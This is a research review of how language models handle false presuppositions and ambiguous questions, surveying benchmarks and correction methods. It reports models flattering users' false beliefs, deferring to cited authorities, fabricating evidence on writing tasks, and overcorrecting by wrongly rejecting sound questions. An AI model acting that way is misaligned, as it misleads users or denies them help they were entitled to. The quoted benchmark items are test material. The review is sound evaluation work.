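*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) uses about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, most of them labelled true or false. One false claim is that the Great Sphinx stands east of the Nile. Each claim has five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for a report. The study tested six models, each with and without reasoning (intermediate steps written out before the answer). An LLM judge labelled each response as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing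 or doing neither, and its labels matched those of human annotators well (an F1 of 0.93).

The table gives the share of false claims that three of the reasoning models failed to reject. These figures include responses that took no position.

| Request | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the claim is true | 16% | 21% | 21% |
| Mentions the claim tentatively and asks for more | 21% | 29% | 31% |
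| Calls the claim widely accepted and asks for further evidence | 24% | 33% | 37% |
| Asks for an article confirming the claim | 30% | 39% | 50% |
| Demands a report confirming the claim | 41% | 37% | 70% |

Averaged over all five requests, the six reasoning models left 26–42% of false claims unchallenged. That average includes the neutral question, which presupposes nothing, and two writing tasks, which a model might treat as practice in arguing a case. The middle row is closest to a question with a false presupposition, since asking for "further evidence" presupposes that some exists. On that row, the models left 24–37% of false claims unchallenged. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by about 2 to 11 percentage points, but it also made models less likely to stay neutral, so their wrong answers were more decisive.

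A language model wrote most of the requests, and real users may phrase their beliefs differently. Many of the claims also come from a game that rewarded players for making them hard to judge, so the rates are better evidence of the effect of wording than of how often users will be misled.

### Patients' misconceptions about cancer

*Cancer-Myth* grew out of a comparison in which three cancer physicians rated answers to 25 questions from a support charity's website. They gave GPT-4-Turbo 4.13 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.20 for the site's own medical social workers, but noticed that models often left a patient's mistaken belief uncorrected. In one example, friends have told a woman with advanced lymphoma that she will get no treatment, and her child asks what to expect. The model describes palliative and hospice care, although advanced lymphoma is treatable and sometimes curable. This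 reply could lead the family to give up on treatment that might save her.

*Cancer-Myth* studies the problem on a larger scale. The researchers collected 994 myths about cancer and had language models write patients' questions around them. They kept only the questions on which a target model (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet) failed to notice the false presupposition. Physicians checked 888 of these and approved 585. On the approved questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro fully corrected 27.2% of the false presuppositions, GPT-4-Turbo 15.4% and GPT-4o 5.8%. The current version of the paper includes GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and none of them corrects more than 43%.

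Neither set of figures estimates how often a model would fail a real patient, because the questions were chosen for the test after an earlier model failed them. This put GPT-4o at a particular disadvantage, since about half of the candidate questions were ones it had answered wrongly. Partial corrections also count as failures.

Some of the labeled false presuppositions are also debatable. One family plans regular skin checks for a brother with melanoma and asks how often he should have them. According to the answer key, the model should add that melanoma can develop where dermatologists don't usually look, such as in the eye. This is useful, but the family didn't presuppose otherwise, and a reply that only recommended a schedule could be true and complete. The lymphoma question contains a much clearer false presupposition.

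### Things that do not exist

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, tested presuppositions of existence. They generated just over 62,000 plausible names for things that don't exist by recombining parts of real ones, such as "Battle for Wagner" and "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text. They then asked either whether the thing exists or a question that assumes it does, such as when it began. Any response that didn't abstain counted as a hallucination. Here are the rates for four of their 21 models, in which "names" are those of supposed events, works and places:

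| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Terms: when did it begin? | Names: does it exist? | Names: what does it mean? | Names: when did it begin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 29% | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (medium reasoning) | 2% | 41% | 31% | 4% | 58% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 48% | 86% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 7% | 8% | 1% |

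GPT-OSS shows the pattern from the tiger question most clearly. It almost never claimed that invented terms exist, yet it supplied a date of origin for nearly a third of them. Llama 3.1 did the reverse, and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied dates about as often as it claimed existence. The questions about meaning are weaker evidence, because a model can reasonably guess the meaning of some invented terms from their parts, but it can't reasonably guess a date for something that never existed. For example, levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so it is reasonable to explain the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" as skin inflammation caused by the drug.

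A low rate can also come from general caution. Llama 3.1 8B and the other models that abstained most when Jung and Gonen asked about invented things also tended to abstain more when asked about well-known real things. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11 still contained a false claim about something related.

Searching the web should help, because an invented name returns no matches. Jung and Gonen noticed that chat products with search often abstained, but they give no figures. They warn that search will help less with real but obscure things, and that hospitals and other sensitive settings may not allow it.

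### BullshitBench

BullshitBench, created by Peter Gostev, shows the largest differences between developers. Its second version has 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics that use real terminology and sound legitimate but make no sense. A made-up example in the same style is "How can we lower the viscosity of our company's password policy before an audit?" Three LLM judges grade each response as clear pushback, partial recognition of the problem, or acceptance of the nonsense. Arena, a site that ranks AI models, gives results for 88 configurations (models at different reasoning settings), with rates of clear pushback from 2% to 91%.

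| Developer | Best result listed | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 (multi-agent) | 67% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | 2% |

Some recent models challenge most of these questions. Anthropic's models improved quickly from 43% with Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI's improved from 12% with GPT-4o, while Google's fell back to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The exact ranks are less certain, because Arena says Claude models hold all of the top eleven places, with scores down to 74%, but also gives Qwen a score of 78%.

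Gostev's project page, *BullshitBench v2* (petergpt, 2026), added the chat version of GPT-5.5 on 7 May. The model challenged 73 of the 100 questions, 34 clearly and 39 partially, and accepted the other 27. It gave clear pushback less often than the best GPT-5.4 configuration, although the two aren't directly comparable because the chat model ran at its default setting.

How much credit a partial challenge deserves is debatable. Ashita Orbis's *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, a blog analysis of 8,000 responses, objects that the score mixes the ability to detect nonsense with a style of refusing outright. A model that points out the flaw and then helps with what the user probably meant could end up in the middle category, although many users would prefer that reply. The critique's main statistic, a correlation above 0.95 between a model's score and how often it agrees with any of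 the top scorers, adds little. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of those top scorers, pushes back on nine questions in ten, so agreeing with it is nearly the same as scoring well.

One of the three judges is Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself, but the other two come from OpenAI and Google, which limits any favouritism. If the 91% is an average of the three judges' rates, the other two must have approved at least 86.5% of responses on average, even if Claude approved all of its own. Arena reports that the judges agree about 80% of the time, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

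Steel.dev's *Bullshit Benchmark* has enough questions to separate Claude Sonnet 4.6 from GPT-5.4 overall, but its results for individual subjects are much less certain. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the share a model catches is about 84–95% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 38–58% for GPT-5.4, so chance can't explain the gap. Finance and law have only 15 questions each, and a model that catches seven of 15 could have a true rate between 25% and 70%.

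The most serious weakness of BullshitBench is that every question is nonsense. A model that replied "That makes no sense" to everything would score 100%, so the benchmark can't show whether Claude's pushback is selective. PhantomBench includes real things for comparison, and the current version of Cancer-Myth has 150 questions without false presuppositions.

Arena also concludes that more reasoning doesn't reliably help, and that it made detection worse in most model families outside Anthropic's. Its chart of this effect includes only the models that got worse, so it can't show how common the effect is. Sathyanathan and colleagues found a modest benefit from more reasoning. The two results are compatible, because reasoning through the evidence may help a model judge a claim about the Sphinx, but may just make its answer to a nonsense question more elaborate.

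### Missing knowledge

A model that doesn't know which side of the Nile the Sphinx is on can't correct a user who gets it wrong. The neutral questions in Sathyanathan and colleagues' test give a rough estimate of how many failures come from this kind of ignorance. The six reasoning models failed to reject 15–21% of false claims when simply asked about them, and 24–37% when the request called the claim widely accepted. If the claims a model missed on the neutral question are also among those it missed later, ignorance accounts for roughly 60–70% of the failures when the claim was called widely accepted. On the same assumption, it accounts for less than half of the failures in five of the six models when the user demanded a report.

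The responses to true claims help explain the remaining failures. When the wording changed from neutral to "widely accepted", Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected fewer false claims (down from 84.0% to 76.4%) but accepted more true ones (up from 80.3% to 86.1%). Its overall accuracy barely changed, from 81.2% to 80.2%. The model still distinguished true claims from false ones about as well as before, but it was more likely to accept both. Only the demand for a report reduced its overall accuracy substantially, to 73.9%.

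Direct questions can make models seem to know more than they do, though. Wang and colleagues asked models to judge presuppositions separately from the questions that contained them. Without documents or extra reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of the false presuppositions in Cancer-Myth, but also 67% of the true ones taken from the control questions. On simpler questions built from a database of facts, it rejected 92% of the false presuppositions and 26% of the true ones, so its rejections were more informative there. The same doubt applies to the tiger experiment, since a model that said no to everything would have passed the second step. Jurassic-1's reply that tigers give birth to live young is better evidence of knowledge, because it gives the right reason. Overall, the evidence that models know more than their answers show is strong for general knowledge and weaker for cancer treatment.

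### Learned agreement with users

Preference training could teach a model to confirm people's beliefs because people like it, a tendency called sycophancy. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two reasoning models supported false claims, and some of their findings fit this explanation. In 57% of cases the model had expressed uncertainty while reasoning, and in 43% it presented evidence selectively, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. The models fabricated information in about 12% of cases, nearly always in response to the writing requests.

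Sycophancy can't be the whole explanation, because OPT and Bloom had no preference training but still accepted the premise that tigers lay eggs. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) also provides evidence against it. The paper tested 16 models on statements of belief followed by factual questions, and found that instruction-tuned models tended to follow the stated belief less than models with only pretraining. Larger models also followed it less than smaller ones.

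A tendency to agree with the user may not fully explain why models accept false claims. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) compared prompts that attributed the same wrong answer either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. When the prompt cited the verified source, seven of eight models abandoned 45–88% of the trivia answers they had previously got right. The user's claim had a smaller effect on most models. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was not swayed by either.

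Kumar and Chopra also looked for separate causes inside the models by identifying a pattern of internal activity linked to each kind of endorsement and removing it. In Qwen 3.5, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with a wrong source by 70 percentage points but agreement with a wrong user by only 17. Removing the user pattern reduced agreement with the source by 11 points and with the user by 42. Training a model to disagree with users who are wrong may therefore leave it just as trusting of a misleading document. However, the prompts stated the wrong answer outright, so the results may not fully apply to false assumptions that a question only implies.

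### Accommodation as a conversational habit

Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026), in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, draw on the study of conversation to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. On this view, models, whether or not they are sycophantic, accept presuppositions without comment by default (accommodation) and do too little of the checking that stops people from believing everything they hear (epistemic vigilance).

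This account predicts that a model will accept a false proposition more readily when a question presupposes it than when the question asks about it. The tiger question fits this prediction, as do GPT-OSS's dates for invented terms. A question such as "When did entermolecule chemistry begin?" expresses no opinion for the model to agree with, so sycophancy is a less natural explanation. People also accept more from sources they consider reliable. Kumar and Chopra found that all five open-weight models behaved similarly, following a wrong answer least often when the note was hedged and most often when it cited a verified source.

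But Llama 3.1 was more likely to confirm that an invented term existed than to give it a date, and the account doesn't predict that. Human accommodation also has limits that the early models lacked, since people tend to object when a presupposition is remarkable, such as that tigers lay eggs. Low vigilance in the models would explain this difference, but the reason for the low vigilance would still need explaining.

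Accommodation and sycophancy can also be hard to tell apart, because preference training might strengthen a tendency the model first learned from ordinary text, where most presuppositions are true. A sharper test would take one false belief and independently vary whether the prompt attributes it to the user and whether the question asks about it or takes it for granted. Kumar and Chopra varied who endorsed the belief, and Jung and Gonen varied whether the question took it for granted, but their tasks are too different to combine.

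All three explanations also have to fit the BullshitBench results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pushed back almost twice as often as GPT-5.4, and it's unlikely that this was because it knew twice as much about finance, law and physics. Arena infers that developers can train models to detect nonsense. The results support the view that training can make models push back more often, but the test included no sound questions, so it can't show whether the training improved the models' judgement or only made them more willing to object.

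## Methods for correcting presuppositions and their cost

Most methods for correcting false presuppositions have a model check what a question takes for granted before answering. These checks catch more false presuppositions, but they also lead models to dispute true ones.

### Extract, check, reply

Kim and colleagues proposed a three-step pipeline. One of their examples is the Google search "when is the year of the cat in chinese zodiac".

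1. **Extract the presuppositions.** A parser works out the question's grammar, and a rule for each trigger turns part of the question into a statement. Here "the" produces two statements: that the Chinese zodiac has a year of the cat, and that the context settles which one the user means.
2. **Check each one against a source.** The source is a single Wikipedia page. A model that judges whether one sentence implies another compares the presupposition with every sentence on the page. If any sentence implies it, the presupposition counts as verifiable.
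3. **Compose the reply.** A template puts "This question is unanswerable because we could not verify that" in front of the presupposition that failed.

In the first step, the rules produced 162 statements from 53 questions, and 83% of them were genuine presuppositions. Most of the others were ungrammatical, and a few were things the question did not presuppose. For example, the rule for possessives turned "Bachelor's degree" into the claim that a bachelor has a degree.

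The second step was much weaker. Even after the researchers corrected the presuppositions by hand, the best checker was right 79% of the time, compared with 78% for always choosing the more common label. They also gave the presuppositions and the checker's judgments to an existing question-answering system, but its accuracy at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones rose only from 69.5% to 70.3%. The added information corrected errors on 11.9% of the unanswerable questions and introduced new errors on 9.2%. On answerable questions, it corrected errors on 6.7% and introduced new ones on 9.1%.

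Kim and colleagues also tested whether people want this kind of reply. Five raters at Google compared four replies to each of 100 questions with failed presuppositions. They preferred the reply that named the presupposition to all three alternatives, and most clearly to a bare "This question is unanswerable." The second alternative gave a random sentence from a relevant Wikipedia article as the reason, to check whether raters were just choosing longer replies. The third came from a system that could search all of Wikipedia.

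Every correction in that study was justified, because the researchers picked questions whose presuppositions they were confident had failed. They also wrote the corrections by hand. The study shows that people prefer a good correction to a bare refusal, but it didn't test how they react when a system wrongly disputes something they know to be true.

### Prompts, training and attention heads

The simplest alternative is to change the instructions. The Self-Dual-Critique prompt instructs the model to check the question for errors first, point out any it finds, and otherwise answer normally. Another method uses two prompts. The first asks whether the question contains a false assumption. If the model answers yes, the second states that there is at least one and asks for an explanation, so the model has little chance to correct a mistaken yes.

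Instructions to check premises don't help a model tell which ones are false. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that such a prompt made a model challenge sound and false premises alike, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Wagner then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to decide when to apply the prompt. This tripled the share of justified challenges.

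Other methods keep the pipeline but change one of its steps. "Question to statement" has a language model rewrite the question as a statement before extracting the presuppositions. For example, "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" might become "A linguist invented the lightbulb", which states the false claim directly. If there are no documents to check against, a model writes a passage to serve as evidence, although that passage can repeat the model's own mistakes. PreWoMe has the model write feedback on the question and a plan for answering it, instead of judging each presupposition separately.

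Developers can also train the model to detect false premises. *Won't Get Fooled Again* pairs each of FalseQA's 2,365 false-premise questions with a sound version that differs as little as possible. For example, one question asks for software developed by Edison, and its sound version asks for software developed by Bill Gates. After training on 1,187 pairs, the largest MACAW model classified 87.1% of test questions correctly, but it also labelled 12.6% of ordinary school science questions as "tricky". Mixing ordinary questions into the training cut that to 1.4%, with accuracy on FalseQA almost unchanged at 86.7%. The F1 score of its answers to ordinary questions, which had fallen from 55.0 to 32.3, rose to 49.1. The ordinary questions in training and testing came from the same collection, so false alarms may be more common on other subjects.

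Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on a mix of cancer questions with false presuppositions and sound science questions. When they tested it without documents, it challenged all 100 sound questions about cancer, probably because every cancer question in its training had a false presupposition and it could predict the label from the topic alone. FalseQA's matched pairs of false-premise and sound questions make that shortcut much harder to learn.

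The last method, FAITH, switches off the attention heads that seem to contribute most to accepting false premises. Attention heads are model components that carry information from one token to another. Wang and colleagues switched off heads that earlier researchers had identified using questions about films. Across four models and four sets of questions, the share of full corrections rose or fell by no more than four percentage points. Choosing the heads separately for each subject might work better.

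### The comparison by Wang, Shwartz and Gonen

Wang and colleagues compared these methods on questions with and without false presuppositions from four datasets: Cancer-Myth, CREPE, (QA)² and Syn-QA². The questions in Syn-QA² come from a database of facts, and swapping one person or thing in a fact for another produces a false-presupposition question, such as "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?" They tested Gemini 3 Flash and four smaller open models (Gemma 4 E4B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 3 7B). The models were given either no documents, the four most relevant passages, or all the passages collected for a question, and Gemini could also search the web.

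Gemini 3 Flash scored the replies from 1 to 5. On false-presupposition questions, 1 means ignoring or reinforcing the false claim and 5 means correcting it fully. On sound questions, 1 means rejecting the question and 5 means treating it as normal. Three people checked the scoring on every set except Cancer-Myth, which needs medical expertise. Gemini's scores matched theirs about as well as their scores matched one another's.

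The table gives average scores for Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth without documents, calculated from the full results. The last column assumes that 13% of questions have a false presupposition, the rate Wang and colleagues estimated from a small sample of chats.

| Method | False-presupposition questions | Sound questions | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
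| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |
| Self-Dual-Critique | 3.16 | 3.90 | 3.80 |
| Extract, check, reply | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.80 |
| Question to statement | 4.37 | 3.47 | 3.59 |
| PreWoMe | 4.52 | 3.64 | 3.75 |
| Ask whether there is a false assumption | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |
| Prompt tuned on false-presupposition questions only | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.86 |

Methods that did better on false presuppositions tended to do worse on sound questions, and Wang and colleagues found the same pattern across almost all their settings. They conclude that direct answering is best overall. In this table, one method matches it, an automatic optimiser called GEPA that repeatedly rewrote the prompt and kept the versions that scored best on both kinds of question. Its lead of 0.01 is too small to be meaningful with 100 questions of each kind, and it had the advantage of being optimised on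 similar questions with the same judge. On Syn-QA², the same approach raised full corrections from 76% to 94%, but also raised outright rejections of sound questions from 8% to 28%.

Web search improved corrections on Syn-QA² with fewer wrong rejections. When Gemini answered questions directly, search raised full corrections from 76% to 89%, and the model still rejected only 8% of sound questions. On Cancer-Myth, direct answers fully corrected 29% of false premises with or without search.

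The scores for sound questions don't measure whether the answers were right. A reply that confidently gives the wrong dose can still score 5 if it doesn't dispute the question. The comparison therefore measures false alarms, which is narrower than the "general QA performance" in the paper's title.

### Why true presuppositions fail the check

To find the weak step, Wang and colleagues skipped extraction and gave the models each question's actual presuppositions to check. In most settings the models rejected over 90% of the false ones, but on Cancer-Myth every model accepted less than half of the true ones. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 96% of Cancer-Myth's false presuppositions and accepted 31% of the true ones. On Syn-QA² the figures were 93.7% and 76.3%.

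They conclude that the checker rejects whatever it can't prove. Gemini's results with documents fit this. On Syn-QA², it accepted 74.0% of true presuppositions from memory but 67.7% when given four passages, as if it treated a claim's absence from the passages as evidence against it. Adding reasoning to the four passages lowered the figure to 53.0%. Four passages helped the smaller models, which had less knowledge to begin with. Gemma's acceptance rate, for example, rose from 9% to 43%.

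The instructions may have made this worse. They required a one-word verdict, "true" or "false", with no option for insufficient evidence, and a "false" verdict led to a prompt to correct the assumption. Kim and colleagues' phrase "we could not verify" avoids turning a lack of evidence into a denial, and a third verdict could do the same here.

Some of the "true" presuppositions in Cancer-Myth are also doubtful when separated from their questions. In one question, an oncologist has strongly recommended that a pregnant woman with breast cancer end her pregnancy, and her husband asks about surrogacy agencies. Cancer-Myth lists the presupposition that ending a pregnancy is recommended for breast cancer treatment. This is questionable as a general claim, because doctors can often treat breast cancer during pregnancy. A checker might be right to reject it, so the 31% may understate how well Gemini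 judges sound questions.

### How many rejections are right

At Gemini's web-search rates, most rejections would be wrong. Suppose 1,000 questions each have one presupposition, and 130 of these are false.

| | At the Cancer-Myth rates | At the Syn-QA² rates |
|---|---|---|
| False presuppositions rejected | 125 | 122 |
| True presuppositions rejected | 600 | 206 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 17% | 37% |

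Real questions usually have several presuppositions, and a checker can wrongly flag each true one. At the Syn-QA² rates, if the checker's errors were independent, a sound question with three presuppositions would pass all three checks only 44% of the time, and about 21% of the questions the checker challenged would have a false presupposition.

The checker's errors don't always reach the user. It rejected 69% of true presuppositions when it received them directly, but when Gemini ran the whole pipeline on Cancer-Myth with web search, 37% of its replies to questions without false presuppositions disputed the question. The pipeline extracts its own presuppositions, which may be easier to confirm than those the researchers wrote.

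### When direct answering stops being best

The weighted score treats a point lost on a false-presupposition question as no worse than a point lost on a sound one. Whether that is reasonable depends on what happens to the user. Compared with direct answering in the table above, PreWoMe gains 2.33 points on each false-presupposition question and loses 1.36 on each sound one. If a point on the first kind matters *r* times as much, PreWoMe is better when

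0.13 × 2.33 × *r* > 0.87 × 1.36,

which means when *r* is above about 3.9. The corresponding figures are 4.7 for question to statement, 6.8 for the basic pipeline and 10.1 for asking whether there is a false assumption. For the prompt tuned on both kinds of question, *r* is 0.9, so that prompt and direct answering are about equally good if the two errors cost the same. Because that prompt is itself a strong alternative, PreWoMe becomes the best choice in the table only when *r* is above about 5.5.

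A ratio of four or more is plausible when a false belief could stop someone from getting treatment. *Cancer-Myth* includes a question about a woman who is skipping her cervical cancer screening because she has no symptoms. If the assistant only suggests other screenings, she could miss an early cancer, whereas a needless caution usually takes a few seconds of a well-informed user's time. The ratio is probably much closer to one for a question about how disk storage is measured. It could be below one when users have knowledge the model lacks, as when an engineer asks about a system she built.

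Medical false alarms can also be serious, so a high-stakes subject doesn't automatically favour more corrections. A patient whose oncologist has rightly recommended surgery might delay it because an assistant called the recommendation a misconception. The physicians who reviewed Cancer-Myth discarded questions where the proposed correction contradicted a treatment that a doctor had chosen and the patient had already begun.

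The break-even point also depends on how common false presuppositions are. If 30% of patients' questions had one, PreWoMe would beat direct answering at a ratio of only 1.4. Wang and colleagues suggest that future work weight the Cancer-Myth results by the rate of false presuppositions in medical questions.

### What a good correction contains

Wang and colleagues give full marks only to replies that identify the false claim, say clearly that it is false, and explain why. *Won't Get Fooled Again* likewise told its annotators that an explanation had to do more than negate the premise. "Anne Frank did not give birth to Goethe" is true, but adding that he was born in 1749, 180 years before her, shows the user why.

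A correction should be no more certain than the evidence supports. In another Cancer-Myth question, a patient had chemotherapy after a breast cancer diagnosis five years ago and asks when "this chemotherapy pain" in her knee will end. An assistant can't rule out chemotherapy as the cause, so it should say that something else may be responsible and suggest that a doctor examine the knee. On Wang and colleagues' scale, a reply that only questions a claim and recommends checking it gets 3 out of 5, so the scale can reward more certainty than is justified.

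*Cancer-Myth* argues that a reply should both correct the misconception and be helpful. That often means answering the nearest sound question to the one the user asked. For example, if a user asks when the next year of the cat is in the Chinese zodiac, the reply can say that the Chinese zodiac has no cat, but the Vietnamese zodiac has one in place of the rabbit, and its next year of the cat is 2035. When "the" in a question wrongly implies that there is only one of something, Kim and colleagues suggest giving all the answers without pointing out the false presupposition.

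Sometimes the original question still deserves an answer after the correction. One patient believes that muscle-invasive bladder cancer always requires immediate surgery and asks how to recover faster. The reply should mention that some patients can be treated effectively without surgery, then give the recovery advice, because this patient may still need an operation. For a woman who feels well and is skipping her cervical screening, a list of alternatives could undermine the correction by suggesting that they replace the test. The reply should instead explain that she still needs screening because early cervical cancer often causes no symptoms.

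When a false premise has two likely corrections, a short reply can give both. Someone who asks when Marie Curie discovered uranium may have the wrong scientist or the wrong element, so the assistant can say that Klaproth discovered uranium in 1789 and that the Curies discovered polonium and radium in 1898.

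## Ambiguous and underspecified questions

The question "What is the capital of Georgia?" has no single answer, because the capital is Tbilisi if Georgia means the country and Atlanta if it means the American state. It has no false presupposition, since both places have a capital. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, contrast it with "Where is the Colosseum?", which people might answer with "Rome", "Italy" or "Europe". All three answers are true at once, so nobody needs to ask what the user meant.

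### Ambiguity, underspecification and vagueness

At least three different defects can make a question unclear, and people call all of them "ambiguity". The tests below work best in the order shown.

| Defect | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Can two fair paraphrases of the question ask for different things and have different answers? | "What is the capital of Georgia?"; "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" |
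| Underspecification | Once the meaning of every word is clear, does the answer still depend on a fact that the question omits? | "How much Prednisone should I give my dog?"; "How long is the flight to New York?" |
| Vagueness | Once the meaning and all the facts are clear, do borderline cases remain? | "How many tall buildings does Chicago have?"; "At what age is a person old?" |

The film request in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) is grammatically ambiguous. The budget might apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and a database query has to use one reading.

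Adding "from London" to the flight question supplies the missing fact without changing what any word means. The same rule, the flying time from the starting point to New York, gives the answer for every city. No such rule connects Tbilisi with Atlanta, the capitals of the two Georgias. An ambiguous question also tends to have a few readings that a reply could list, whereas a missing fact such as a dog's weight can take many values.

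More facts don't help answer a vague question. A list of the heights of all Chicago's buildings would not show where "tall" begins, so a good reply picks a cut-off and states it. The school problem in which Jack receives "some" emails is underspecified by these tests because he received a definite number, although people often call such quantities vague.

Names and pronouns can make a question either ambiguous or underspecified. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. "Annie" could count as the name of three films (ambiguity) or of one story whose version is missing (underspecification). The distinction matters little here because specifying the film's year resolves the question in both cases.

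Lee and colleagues treat two answers as belonging to the same reading if one reply could contain both without making either incorrect, irrelevant or misleading. Ten suggestions for organizing a desk therefore belong to the same reading, as do several filming locations for one film. Lee and colleagues also exclude questions whose readings all have the same answer, since a system can answer those without knowing which reading the user meant.

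### In the question or in the listener

"Georgia" can mean a country or a U.S. state, but someone who has just been discussing a trip through the Caucasus clearly means the country. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, consider the question of where the World Cup will be held. Most people who ask want the name of the host country, but fans who live there probably want to know the cities. They conclude that ambiguity is "a function of both the interpreter and the query".

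*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) also relates ambiguity to the model's knowledge. Its example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. The paper defines a question's world ambiguity as the full set of correct answers, and its model ambiguity as the subset a particular model knows. On this account, a model that knows both answers should ask which film the user means, a model that knows one should give it, and a model that knows neither should abstain.

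Lee and colleagues object to definitions tied to a particular model, because a question's label could then change whenever a developer updates the model. Such definitions also overlook the user, since someone who has just watched the 2016 film is misled by the answer "Sterling Holloway" even if the model has no information about that film. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their model-based set leaves out readings that a model can identify but can't answer. A model that has information about the remake, but not its cast, should at least say which film its answer is for.

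It therefore seems better to define ambiguity by the question and its context, and to treat a model's failure to find a reading as a gap in its knowledge. Model ambiguity still helps predict what a particular system can do about the question.

### How many real questions have several answers

The best-known estimate comes from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), which took 14,042 Google searches from Natural Questions and had crowdworkers look for every plausible answer to each, using a search box limited to English Wikipedia. If the workers found several answers, they edited the question slightly for each one so that only that answer fitted. For example, when the question was in which season of *Grey's Anatomy* Meredith and Derek get married, they added "informally" for season 5 and "legally" for season 7.

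Two workers did this for each development and test question. A third then checked and combined their answers, unless the first two matched exactly, which happened in 37% of cases. Each training question had one worker and no check. Workers found more than one answer for 51% of development questions, 56% of test questions and 47% of training questions. Min and colleagues suspect the training figure is lower because a single worker misses some readings.

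In a sample of 100 development items, the most common source of ambiguity was which event the question meant (39%), as with the two weddings. Other sources were a property (27%), a person or thing (23%), the type of answer wanted (16%) and time (13%). Some items had more than one source.

The workers were asked to find as many answers as possible and could not ask the searchers what they had meant, so they included some readings that few searchers can have had in mind. For the question of when the first Harry Potter film came out, they listed both 16 November 2001, when it reached cinemas, and 4 November, when it premiered in Leicester Square. Tang and colleagues found other cases where the edits changed the question. For "the latest version of iPhone software", the data set has separate answers for 2017, 2016 and June 2014, although only one version is the latest at any given time.

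Lee and colleagues rechecked 1,679 of the questions, after removing those whose answers change over time, and relabelled 206 from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 the other way. By their totals, about 605 had originally been labelled ambiguous, so they overturned about a third of those labels. At the same rates, the development figure of 51% would fall to about 34%, but this is a rough estimate because their sample was not designed to produce it. Their rule removes only answers that are compatible with one another, so the Harry Potter question, whose dates conflict, would still count as ambiguous.

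There are also reasons to take the original figure of over 50% seriously. When several annotators answered the same test question for Natural Questions, two of their answers matched only 49.2% of the time. Some mismatches come from differences in wording, but Min and colleagues attribute many to ambiguity. A searcher may also need a reading they did not have in mind. For example, a reply that mentions only season 5 could mislead someone who doesn't know that Meredith and Derek marry twice. The figure is best understood as the share of searches for which a careful researcher can find a second answer. A single answer would probably mislead a much smaller share of searchers, which AmbigQA can't measure.

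### Missing times, places and preferences

Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, studied questions whose answers depend on when or where someone asks them. They estimated that such questions make up about 16.5% of the same Google searches. For example, "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?" had the answer Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014. Three annotators judged whether each question depended on its context, and at least two had to agree.

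Questions whose answers depend on place were scarce in earlier collections because annotators had often rejected them as ambiguous. Zhang and Choi made their own by deleting the location from questions that named one. One question about a particular country became "When was the last time states were created?", whose answer is 1959 for the United States and 1996 for Nigeria. These questions are useful for testing systems, but they don't measure how often people leave out a place by accident. Annotators also sometimes disagreed about them, as with "when were electric trains introduced", which could be about one country or about the first such trains anywhere.

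A missing time or place is often easier to handle than a missing detail such as a person's weight, because an assistant may already know today's date and roughly where the user is. But knowing the date isn't always enough. Zhang and Choi gave a search-based system an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia, and it was still about 15 percentage points less accurate on questions whose answers had changed since its training data was collected than on those whose answers hadn't.

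*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of missing details, with about 12,000 questions in eight categories that include all the defects above and some others.

| CLAMBER category | Example | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | Find the price of Samsung Chromecast | False presupposition (Google makes the Chromecast) |
| Contradiction | Two worked examples fit two different rules, and the rules disagree about the next case | Ambiguity |
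| Lexical | Tell me about the source of Nile (the river or a board game) | Ambiguity |
| Semantic | When did he land on the moon? | Underspecification if nobody has been mentioned; ambiguity if two astronauts have |
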